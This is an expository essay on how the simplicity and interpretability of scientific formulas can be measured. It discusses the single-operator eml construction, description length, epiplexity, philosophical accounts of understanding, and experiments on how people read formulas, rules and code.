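A language doesn't have to be rigged to give surprising results. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that one operation

eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y)

together with the constant 1 generates everything on a scientific calculator, including arithmetic, roots, trigonometric functions and the number π. Odrzywołek, a physicist in Kraków, found it by starting from a list of 36 constants, variables and functions and repeatedly searching for smaller sets that could reproduce the whole list.

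Since ln 1 = 0, eml(x, 1) is exp(x). The logarithm takes three steps. First, eml(1, x) gives e − ln x. Taking the exponential of that gives eᵉ/x. Finally, eml(1, eᵉ/x) is e − (e − ln x), which is ln x. Subtraction follows, because eml(ln x, exp(y)) equals x − y.

One can count symbols in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after its inputs and needs no brackets. For example, x + y becomes x y +, which has three symbols. In the eml language, exp(x) takes three symbols, ln x takes seven and x − y takes 11. Addition has to come from subtractions:

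x + y = e − ((e − y) − x)

Here e − y takes five symbols, subtracting x adds ten, and subtracting the result from e adds four, so addition takes 19 in total. Odrzywołek's search found nothing shorter. In this language, addition is longer than multiplication, which takes 17 symbols.

A formula can have fewer symbols because its language has more to choose from, so it is fairer to count bits as well. Each symbol takes about 5.2 bits in a language of 36 symbols, but only 2 bits in a language whose only symbols are x, y, 1 and eml.

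| Formula | Calculator language | eml language |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 symbols, 15.5 bits | 19 symbols, 38 bits |
| exp(x) − ln(y) | 5 symbols, 25.8 bits | 3 symbols, 6 bits |

The ranking reverses whichever of the two counts is used. The eml language has only one operator and one constant, so it is hard to object that it is too complicated.

Operators closely related to eml give different rankings again. Stachowiak (2026), in *Algebraic structure behind Odrzywołek's EML operator*, explains that the method works because the operator combines a function and its inverse by subtraction, or by something that behaves like subtraction. The function then always takes three symbols and its inverse seven. The exponential is therefore shorter than the logarithm with eml, but longer with the operator ln(x) − exp(y) and the constant minus infinity.

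Odrzywołek's result doesn't cover the roots of every polynomial, because "elementary" here means the functions of a scientific calculator, as *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026) explains. Some formulas also pass through complex numbers on the way to a real answer, and the shortest ones may use the logarithm of zero. For ordinary positive inputs, the two formulas in the table avoid these problems, except that the sum passes through complex numbers when y is greater than e.

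### Why formulas can differ by more than a constant

The invariance theorem does not guarantee a fixed difference in length between the eml language and the calculator language, because neither allows a formula to define an operation and use it again. A sum of n variables has 2n − 1 symbols in the calculator language, while extending the construction above gives 10n − 1 in the eml language. The gap therefore grows with the length of the sum, and for 100 variables the totals are 199 and 999.

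Definitions would stop the gap from growing. Somebody using eml could define "add" once, in 19 symbols, and then write sums almost as briefly as everybody else. The definitions of all the calculator's functions would form a glossary of fixed length, which would correspond to the interpreter in the invariance theorem.

Without definitions, the gap in description length between two languages can grow exponentially. Squaring x ten times gives x¹⁰²⁴, which takes 11 symbols in a language with a squaring symbol. In a language with only multiplication, it must be written as a product of 1,024 copies of x, which takes 2,047 symbols. No shorter formula exists, because each x adds at most one to the power. A programmer would avoid the long formula by defining squaring once and applying it ten times.

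This limits what node counts can show in symbolic regression, where the formulas usually have no definitions. Changing the set of operators can lengthen one formula slightly and another enormously, rather than adding the same amount to every formula.

Definitions can also make a theory look far simpler than it is. In the second volume of the *Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman joked that one can write all of physics as U = 0. He rearranged each law so that its right-hand side is zero, turning F = ma into F − ma = 0, and defined U as the sum of the squares of the left-hand sides. Since squares can't be negative, U is zero only if every law holds. The equation has three symbols, but nobody can calculate anything with it without going back to the original laws.

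If a description's length includes its definitions, introducing U doesn't shorten it, because the definition of U contains all the laws. Feynman contrasted U, which he meant as a joke, with the compact four-dimensional notation for electromagnetism, which also combines several equations into one. That notation is useful because the laws keep the same form for observers moving at different constant velocities. It also works for other laws with this property, so physicists can learn it once and use it in many equations, whereas they would use the definition of U only once.

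### Taking the language from scientific practice

Mathematics alone doesn't determine which language to use, so scientists could use the one they already have. Constantin and colleagues counted the symbols in 100 formulas from Feynman's lectures, 78 from Wikipedia, 71 proposals about the early universe, and the 852 formulas from the handbook. In the handbook, variables make up 27 per cent of all symbols, multiplication 22 per cent, addition three per cent, and exponentials and logarithms less than one per cent each. If we rank the symbols by frequency, each is on average about 28 per cent rarer than the one before it in three of the four collections. Constantin and colleagues suggest using these statistics to decide how probable a formula is before seeing the data.

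A code based on the frequencies uses −log₂ f bits for a symbol with frequency f. With the handbook's frequencies, a variable takes 1.9 bits and a plus sign 5.1. The formula x + y then takes about 9 bits and exp(x) − ln(y) more than 22, so x + y again ranks as simpler, as most people would expect.

But the frequencies partly reflect convention. Constantin and colleagues note that multiplication and division are common because the units on both sides of an equation must match, and that physicists prefer familiar forms and give short names to functions they use often. In the collection about the early universe, most authors choose units in which constants such as the speed of light equal 1, which makes multiplication and division less frequent. Frequency also falls more slowly from one symbol to the next most common. The collections leave out laws with derivatives or integrals, such as Maxwell's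 equations in their usual form.

Constantin and colleagues suspect the pattern might also reflect something about nature. To test this, they propose generating formulas by artificial evolution, selecting only for accuracy on physical data, and checking whether the same frequencies appear. They report that preliminary experiments support the idea, but these experiments are much weaker evidence than the counts.

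Desmond describes a case in which past practice decides the outcome. Many cosmologists think that the universe expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang, driven by a field φ whose energy follows some unknown formula. Only three measured numbers are available to test the candidates. With the k ln n charge for symbols, the best formula was

exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

The formula has few nodes, but Desmond thinks it unlikely to come from a sensible theory of particles. The researchers then used a method from language processing to learn which combinations of symbols occur in published theories, and gave familiar combinations shorter codes. This method can distinguish sin x₁ + sin x₂ from sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), even though they contain the same symbols. The best-scoring formula was then θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) with one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) with another.

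Both new formulas look more like physics, as the researchers wanted. But with so little data, the result mostly reflects what earlier theorists liked to write, and it still depends on the set of operators.

Basing a code on practice can also hide a useful new idea. The relativistic formula for combining speeds, (u + v)/(1 + uv), has nine nodes, while the version that adds rapidities, tanh(artanh u + artanh v), has six. The handbook's frequencies give the second version a much longer code, because hyperbolic functions and their inverses are rare. Yet the second version contains rapidity, the idea that physicists found worth naming. A code based on practice is sensible for guessing which formula a physicist would write next, but it is a poor way to decide which formula would be simplest to somebody who had learned different concepts.

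### Limiting the observer's computation

Finzi and colleagues respond to a different weakness of Kolmogorov complexity, which is that it ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. An encrypted message may have a short program that produces it, but to anyone without the key it looks random. They therefore consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and define

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

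Here |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it assigns to the data, and E is the average over possible data sets. This is the two-part code again, with a limit on computation. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

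Their experiments with cellular automata show the difference. In these systems, each cell in a row is on or off, and a rule determines its next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so eight bits specify any rule. All 256 rules are equally short, and so are the programs that apply them.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the models soon made the best possible predictions, so there was little structure to learn and little randomness left. With rule 30, they made no progress, and the results looked entirely random. With rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, which means high epiplexity and some remaining randomness.

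Nobody can search all programs that run within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate epiplexity. The simpler method adds up how much the network's prediction error exceeds its final level over the course of training. A large total means the network gradually absorbed a lot of information from the data. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from examples that another generates, usually takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two mostly rank data sets similarly.

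Epiplexity still depends on the language, because its definition fixes one universal machine and |P| depends on that choice. The estimates also leave out the bits needed to describe the network's design and the training method. This omission matters little for the cellular automata, where the data ran to 100 million tokens, but the missing description would be far longer than a 34-bit formula. The invariance theorem works well for large objects for the same reason, so epiplexity doesn't help decide whether x + y is simpler than exp(x) − ln(y).

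It also measures something other than simplicity. Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, where more structure is often better, so a high value is not a fault. It does help explain why the shortest rule may be of little use to somebody without enough computation to run it. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules, small patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computation can ignore these patterns and apply the rules to every cell, but one with less computation does better to learn the kinds of patterns and how they move, even though that description is longer than the rules. The observers in the experiments were neural networks, however, and a person looking at the same rows of cells might find different patterns.

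## Whether a simple equation is understood without knowing why it holds

A scientist who has found the shortest formula that fits some data may still have no idea why it holds. Many researchers who develop methods for finding equations in data would call the formula interpretable anyway. Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan object to this use of the word in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*. They examined 16 works on such methods, including the original SINDy paper, and mostly had to infer the word's meaning from context because few of the works define it.

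The 16 works reviewed give interpretability three meanings. All 16 tie it to *sparsity*, which here means that an equation is compact and uses familiar functions, a broader sense than having few terms. Eight also tie it to *transparency*, which means that a reader can tell from the equation how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two tie it to *mechanism*, which means that the reader knows what the expression stands for physically.

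### Short equations without a meaning

Suppose an engineer clamps one end of a beam, pushes on the free end with a force F and records how far that end moves, u. A search for a short formula returns

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

with both coefficients positive. The engineer recognises λ₁F as ordinary elastic bending, in which twice the force gives twice the movement. The second term represents the way a beam stiffens once it has bent a long way. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.05, with u in millimetres and F in newtons, the formula gives the largest movement, 20 millimetres, at 20 newtons, and no movement at all at 40. A beam does not straighten when somebody pushes it harder, so the engineer knows not to use the formula above 20 newtons.

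Now let F be the hours a student spends preparing for a test and u the student's marks above the average. With the same coefficients, marks peak at 20 hours and return to average at 40. The formula is as short as before and its shape is as easy to see, but it is no longer clear what the two terms stand for. The formula doesn't show whether the fall after 20 hours is real, perhaps because struggling students study longest, or only comes from fitting a parabola. Rowan and Doostan conclude that the engineer's understanding came from already knowing mechanics. They add that an engineer who recognises both terms has not discovered much, because both effects were already known.

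Their next example is an equation for how a concentration c changes with position x and time t. The substance could be bacteria in a stream:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄|∂c/∂x|c = 0

If the coefficients are positive, the λ₁ term describes the current carrying the bacteria along, the λ₂ term their spreading out, and the λ₃ term their multiplying. The λ₄ term removes bacteria fastest where they are numerous and their concentration changes steeply, which no known process does. Rowan and Doostan say that the equation would not be fully interpretable even if it predicted new data well. Someone might object that the λ₄ term is obviously unphysical, but Rowan and Doostan answer that people who can only interpret terms they already know can't make discoveries this way.

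They contrast this with a formula that other researchers obtained from a sparse neural network, for the energy Ψ stored in a rubber-like material:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 ln[(1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 (1 + e^(0.755I₁))^0.515 (1 + e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J))^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

J measures the change in volume, and I₁ and I₂ measure how the material has stretched. An engineer knows exactly what the formula is for, although nobody could tell how the material behaves by looking at it. The formula turns a deformation into a stored energy, and the way the energy changes with the deformation gives the forces. The 6.686 makes the energy of the undeformed material (I₁ = I₂ = 3 and J = 1) about zero. A full-sized neural network could also compute the stored energy from the deformation, and Rowan and Doostan would call that network interpretable too.

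### Kepler's laws before and after Newton

Papers on equation discovery often compare their methods to the work of Johannes Kepler, who published two laws of planetary motion in 1609 and a third in 1619. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The third law is that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a, half the longest diameter of its orbit. If we measure T in years and a in multiples of Earth's value, this becomes T² = a³. For Jupiter, a is 5.20, which gives a period of 11.9 years.

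Kepler could not have explained why the power is three. He suspected that the Sun pushed the planets along with something like magnetism, but this did not lead him to the correct reason. Rowan and Doostan therefore say that the laws were not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later. For a circular orbit of radius a, the derivation of the third law is short. The acceleration that the Sun's gravity produces, GM/a², has to equal the acceleration of a body moving in a circle, 4π²a/T². Rearranging gives

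T² = (4π²/GM)a³

This equation has the same form as Kepler's law, but it also explains the constant, which contains the Sun's mass, M. Astronomers can therefore work out the Sun's mass from a planet's orbit, and Jupiter's mass from the orbits of its moons. The derivation also shows that Kepler's law is slightly wrong, because the planet pulls on the Sun too. M should be the sum of the two masses, which shortens Jupiter's predicted year by about two days.

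Rowan and Doostan base their definition on cases like these. They call a learned model interpretable, regardless of the length of its formula, if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles or if it is an empirical component of a model that scientists can derive. Kepler's laws now meet the first condition. The energy formula meets the second, because engineers use it inside equations that follow from conservation laws.

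Fields differ in which principles they treat as basic. Engineers treat thermodynamics as basic, while statistical physicists derive it from the motion of molecules. Rowan and Doostan accept that a statistical physicist might therefore find the energy formula uninterpretable.

### New principles and later derivations

By this definition, a newly discovered basic principle is not interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this and say it limits interpretable discovery to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science, meaning work within an accepted theory. In their view, physicists get used to basic principles rather than interpret them. Christiaan Huygens found gravitational attraction absurd, and Leibniz tried to explain it with a fluid-like aether, but later physicists were happy to reason with it.

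It is reasonable to say that a basic law has no derivation, since explanations have to stop somewhere, but less reasonable to conclude that nobody can interpret it. Rowan and Doostan want interpretable models so that scientists can fit new findings into existing knowledge, and they cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that good explanations account for many facts with few laws. Newton's law of gravitation is a strong example, since it accounted for Kepler's laws, falling bodies and the tides. The definition counts only what a model can be derived from, but a model's consequences connect it to existing knowledge just as well.

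The definition is also too broad. In the solar system study described earlier, the researchers put the neural network's forces into Newton's second law of motion, which made the network an empirical component of a model derived from basic principles. By the definition, it was therefore already interpretable before anyone found the formula for gravity in it. Yet the researchers could see from the formula, and not from the network's weights, that the force falls with the square of the distance.

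Rowan and Doostan still recommend looking for short equations, because a short equation is more likely to appear at the end of some later derivation. Suppose the bacteria in the stream don't multiply or die. One method represents their movement with a deep neural network, while another returns

∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x²

Neither model is interpretable to somebody who has never heard of currents or diffusion. But this person might later reason that bacteria pass any point at a rate of vc − D ∂c/∂x. The first term comes from a current of speed v, and the second from random movement, which carries more bacteria out of crowded water than into it. The number of bacteria in a short stretch of water changes by the number entering minus the number leaving, which gives the equation above, with λ₁ = v and λ₂ = D. Nobody is likely to arrive at a particular network with thousands of weights this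 way.

A simple equation can be easier to derive later from a deeper theory. Kepler's laws were simple enough for Newton to derive, and the derivation was important evidence for his theory. But this benefit is limited to equations that somebody might one day derive. Rowan and Doostan doubt that short formulas have much value for empirical relations such as the energy stored in rubber. That seems too strong, because engineers may still want to see at a glance whether a formula gives sensible energies under extreme stretching.

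### Interpretable or explainable

Gambhir and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can understand its form, at least approximately, and explainable if they can also connect it to existing knowledge. Many models are interpretable without being explainable. The lecture slides *Interpreting "Interpretability" In ML and Physics* (Gambhir, 2025) even include look-up tables among them. Gambhir and colleagues think explainable models are generally at least somewhat interpretable, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can connect it to anything.

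Their dark matter example shows the difference. A common formula for the density of a galaxy's dark matter halo at distance r from the centre is

ρ(r) = ρ₀ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

The parameter ρ₀ sets the overall density, and rₛ is roughly the distance at which the curve becomes steeper. Far inside rₛ, doubling the distance halves the density, and far outside, it cuts the density to an eighth. Astronomers can read all this from the formula, but the formula doesn't explain why the same shape keeps appearing in simulations.

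In the table, we apply both sets of definitions to the same cases, although Rowan and Doostan do not discuss halos and Gambhir and colleagues do not discuss Kepler. The first column is interpretability as Rowan and Doostan define it. The other two are interpretability and explainability as Gambhir and colleagues define them.

| Model | Derivable, or part of a derivable model | Understandable form | Connected to existing knowledge |
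|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's laws before Newton | No | Yes | No |
| Kepler's laws after Newton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halo formula | Depends on its use | Yes | Only partly |
| Energy formula for rubber | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Newton's law of gravitation when new | No | Yes | Yes |

For Kepler's laws, the two sets of definitions differ only in wording. Before Newton, the form of the laws was clear but the reason for them was unknown. Rowan and Doostan call such laws uninterpretable, while under the other definitions they are interpretable but not explainable.

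The halo formula is harder to classify. An astronomer who wants to know how fast stars orbit can use it to work out the mass, then calculate the speeds with Newton's law. Used this way, the formula is an empirical component, like the energy formula, so it is interpretable by Rowan and Doostan's definition. If the astronomer wants to know why halos have this shape, no derivation on paper gives a generally accepted answer, but computer simulations produce such halos from little more than Newton's law of gravitation. If a simulation counts as a derivation, the formula is interpretable even though astronomers can't explain its shape. To avoid this result, "derive" has to mean a derivation that a person can follow. That makes simplicity part of the definition again, because people can't follow derivations of unlimited length.

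Researchers disagree about whether basic laws are interpretable. Gambhir and colleagues treat Newtonian gravity as a standard example of a model that is both interpretable and explainable. They say the most explainable model would be a "theory of everything", from which physicists could derive the rest of what they know. Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, that theory would be uninterpretable.

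The distinction between form and explanation is also useful when a search returns something unexpected. Gambhir and colleagues imagine that symbolic regression on gravitational data gives the potential energy

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could blame the search's measure of simplicity, trust the formula less, or conclude that the theory was incomplete. The third response would have been right, since general relativity adds a term of this form to the orbit equation. The physicist could not have explained the term, but could have seen that it matters most at small distances and so looked first at Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun. Gambhir and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results would count as an error and which as a discovery, because either verdict is easy to justify afterwards.

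### Understanding as a skill

For the philosopher Henk de Regt, understanding depends on the scientist as well as the theory. According to the review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with such a theory and the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

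Feynman's U = 0 fails this test despite being short, and a longer theory can pass it for people with the right training. De Regt and Dieks (2005) point out in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that the theories that count as intelligible can change over time. This fits the history of gravity fairly well, since physicists became comfortable with attraction at a distance as they learned to work with it. But it doesn't fit Huygens, an outstanding mathematician who could follow Newton's reasoning and still thought the attraction absurd.

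Kepler's laws count as more understandable on de Regt's account than on Rowan and Doostan's. By the second law, a planet moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun. The Earth is closest in early January, so an astronomer can see without any calculation that winter in the northern hemisphere must be shorter than summer. The difference is more than four days. The astronomer can use the law to explain this difference without knowing why the law holds.

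De Regt's account has trouble excluding bad explanations. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt says that the crucial condition for understanding is that a theory is intelligible, not that it is true. This allows useful idealisations, such as a pendulum with an infinitely small swing. But the reviewer objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, could also meet de Regt's conditions. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it, which many people would say gets the explanation backwards. Wetzel and colleagues make a related point, that people can feel they understand something when they do not.

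### Understanding from a model nobody can read

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a model can help scientists understand a phenomenon even if they know little about how the model works. In Sullivan's view, the usual limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models.

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, although the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. The model shows that mild preferences could produce segregation. Researchers did not test whether they do so in real cities until many years later, when they found limited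 evidence that they do. Knowing how a programmer coded the model would not have helped to answer that question.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is closely related to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients in the training data.
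- A network called deep patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical problems. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly relies on doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is weaker.
- A third network guessed from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women. Its makers suggested that this supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose. The link to that theory is very weak.

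Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain the difference. But if scientists knew only that Schelling's model turns a mixed board into a segregated one, and nothing about the coins' preferences, the model would not help them understand segregation. It is also unclear how much the skin cancer network adds to a doctor's understanding, because most of the explanation comes from what dermatologists already knew. Sullivan replies that the network can find new visual patterns for dermatologists to investigate, but they would still have to find out why the patterns go with cancer.

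Sullivan's argument therefore does not show that we can do without knowing the mechanisms in nature. It concerns not knowing how the model works, whereas Kepler knew exactly how to use his laws but didn't know why planets obey them. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Kepler's kind of ignorance is the real obstacle with machine learning. Jensen uses the term *mechanism uncertainty* for cases where the model has found a dependency in the data but nobody knows what causes it. The makers of deep patient were in this position, with plenty of data but no mechanism. Schelling did propose a mechanism, but he lacked evidence that it operated in real cities.

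Jensen concludes that machine learning models are best seen as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) makes the same comparison, because researchers build most of these models using little theory from the field where they apply them. Kepler's laws were phenomenological too. There was good evidence that they described the planets by the time Newton derived them, so a lack of such evidence was not their main shortcoming.

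Without knowing why Kepler's laws held, astronomers could answer only some questions about orbits. They could work out that a planet twice as far from the Sun as the Earth would take 2.8 years to go round, but not that a planet at the Earth's distance would take only eight and a half months if the Sun were twice as heavy.

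## What experiments show about simplicity and human understanding

Researchers have tested how easily people can work with a model by asking them to copy formulas, predict a model's output, work out what a program prints, catch a model's mistakes and choose the more believable of two rules. Simpler models did better on some of these tasks but not on others, so whether a simpler model counts as easier to understand depends on the task used to measure understanding.

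### Copying formulas

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, tested the physicist's preference for short formulas. Their 20 participants had or were studying for graduate degrees, in subjects from physics to accounting. They saw each formula on a screen for ten seconds, then wrote it down from memory and rated how easy it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

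Across 25 formulas, the number of operators explained 80 per cent of the variance in the typical ratings, and the depth of the expression tree explained 65 per cent. These figures overlap because longer formulas tend to be deeper. At least 16 people correctly copied each formula of up to seven symbols, but no more than two did so for any formula of 16 or more symbols.

Even so, formulas of the same length could get very different results:

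| Formula | Symbols | Median rating | Correct copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2t + uy | 7 | 0.25 | 20 |
| e^√(log t²) | 5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| log x + log y − log t − log x | 11 | 0.38 | 12 |
| tx/u − (y − z)/x | 11 | 0.63 | 2 |
| tx + uy + zy + xu + tz | 19 | 0.64 | 2 |

To explain such differences, Icke and Rosenberg also counted blocks, the distinguishable parts of a formula, such as each of the four logarithms in the sum above. Their linear model predicted difficulty from a formula's length, its depth, and the number and average size of its blocks. With the other quantities held fixed, an extra block lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.26, about as much as three extra symbols raised it. Both length and grouping therefore mattered, but the size of each effect is uncertain because the four quantities are related and there were only 25 formulas.

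People can copy a formula without understanding what it describes. Icke and Rosenberg did not test whether anyone noticed that the two log x terms cancel in log x + log y − log t − log x. Nearly everyone could copy e^√(log t²), but most people would struggle to sketch its graph.

For the same reason, the ratings can't show which measure of formula complexity is best. Kommenda and colleagues' symbol-weighted measure gives 0.2t + uy a score of 15 and e^√(log t²) a score with 78 digits, yet people rated the two equally easy. The measure is clearly a poor guide to what people can copy, but it might still be a good guide to how easily they can picture what a function does.

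### Predicting a model's output

Having few parameters does help people predict what a model will do, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), but only if people can see the parameters. They recruited 1,250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. For some, the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while for others it used eight. Some could see the coefficients and others could not. The two-feature model was

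price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two models gave the same rounded prices for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each of 12 new ones. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed best. Those who saw the eight-feature model's coefficients did worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients. A repeat with 750 other people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

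People who saw the short formula also seem to have learned it. In a pilot for a later experiment, they gave price estimates for an apartment that were close to the model's prediction, which they had not yet seen.

A study of rules gave less support to the computer scientist's preference for simple, named parts. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. Participants used short sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they could not rely on what they already knew. One rule might be "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, offer dairy or vegetables".

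Participants had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often conditions reappeared, and the number of new concepts. A concept was a combination of conditions that recurred, such as "rainy or windy". Sometimes a separate line defined the concept and gave it a name, and sometimes the rules spelled it out each time. The average effects on the time people took to reach a correct answer, in seconds, were:

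| Change | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Naming the concepts | +7.9 | +13.0 |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

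Naming the concepts did not save time, though a programmer would expect it to. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. Another likely reason is that the rules used each named concept only twice, and the next question was about a different alien, so the participants had little chance to benefit from learning a name. Somebody who maintains a program for years has much more chance to benefit. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts sometimes made programs quicker to follow, if people could recognise what the concepts meant.

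Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, and these results only partly support the comparison. Repetition adds little length to a description in a code that allows definitions, and it took the participants little extra time. But names, which can shorten such a description, made them slower.

### Working out what a program prints

Software companies often use automatic measures of code complexity to flag programs that may be hard to understand. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek, Apel and colleagues compared such measures with the performance of 19 students who read 16 short Java programs in a brain scanner. The students had up to a minute to work out what each program would print. On average, they got 72 per cent right and took 32 seconds per program.

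People gave fewer correct answers about programs with more lines, a larger vocabulary of symbols or more dependencies between variables. The rank correlations were between −0.41 and −0.46, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Cyclomatic complexity, a popular measure that counts the independent paths through a program, had almost no relationship with correct answers.

The number of paths through a program can be a very poor guide to how hard the program is to understand, as two 17-line programs show. One, a check for hurricanes, had a path count of 7, and everybody got it right, in 21.5 seconds on average. The other, which averaged a list of numbers, had a path count of only 3, but fewer than half got it right, and the average time was 49 seconds. Peitek and colleagues point out that readers of the hurricane program could skip the remaining tests once they had found the answer, so they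 did not need to follow every path included in the count.

They also cite earlier work in which programmers found flat code easier than nested code and had less trouble with code that repeated the same construction. This fits the copying experiment, where people rated the long sum of products, which has 19 symbols, about as difficult as tx/u − (y − z)/x, which has 11.

The scanner measured effort directly. Activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas active when the mind wanders, dropped more for longer programs and those with larger vocabularies. Areas associated with attention and working memory were more active for programs with more symbols or more dependencies between variables. But effort is hard to interpret as a measure of understanding, because brain activity can be high in readers who are succeeding as well as in those who are struggling. The nine best students had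 more activity than the others in Broca's area, a region involved in processing grammar.

The study was small, and its measures of complexity partly overlapped. No program was longer than 30 lines, so the results also can't show how finely to divide a large program. *CogAdapt* (2026), a paper on language models for programming, reports that other researchers combine brain measurements with eye tracking to connect effort to the code people are looking at.

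### Catching a wrong prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when that output is unreasonable. They used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model valued it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than it would give the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not. The number of features in the model made little difference to how much people corrected it.

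The researchers considered two explanations. People who could see the coefficients may have stuck to the model's high price because they had just worked it out themselves. They may also have missed the strange combination of rooms because they were looking at the coefficients. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model's price.

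In a fourth experiment, 800 people saw the model's prediction without first guessing it, so they had no guess to stick to. People again did worse when they could see the coefficients. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, seeing the coefficients no longer made a clear difference. This supports the second explanation, which the researchers call information overload. "Distraction" may be a better word, because the model in this experiment had only three numbers.

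The researchers themselves had used the coefficients to find the model's weakness. They saw that every bathroom added $350,000 no matter how few bedrooms there were, and they designed the apartment to exploit this. A visible model can therefore be very useful to somebody looking for faults in it but distract somebody using it to work through a list of apartments.

Simplicity also did not make people rely on the model more when it was right. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. They would have made better estimates by repeating either model's prediction.

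### Finding a rule believable

A person can apply a rule correctly without finding it plausible. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) give the example of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome, which is easy to use but unconvincing as an explanation. They tested whether people find rules with fewer conditions more plausible, a preference that would most closely resemble the statistician's preference for sparse models.

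Researchers showed 158 pairs of rules to 258 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The rules in a pair covered similar numbers of cases but usually had different numbers of conditions. For example, one rule for recognising edible mushrooms used only the smell, while another used the gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour.

In 1,002 judgments, people tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37 between length and plausibility) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for rules about films or traffic accidents.

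Some of this preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". Inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party brings more people than inviting only friends, but in a rule each extra condition can only reduce the number of cases. When the researchers added test questions to screen out people who made this mistake, the preference disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, 44 per cent of people failed the mushroom quiz, compared with 13 per cent before, so those who remained may have differed in other ways too.

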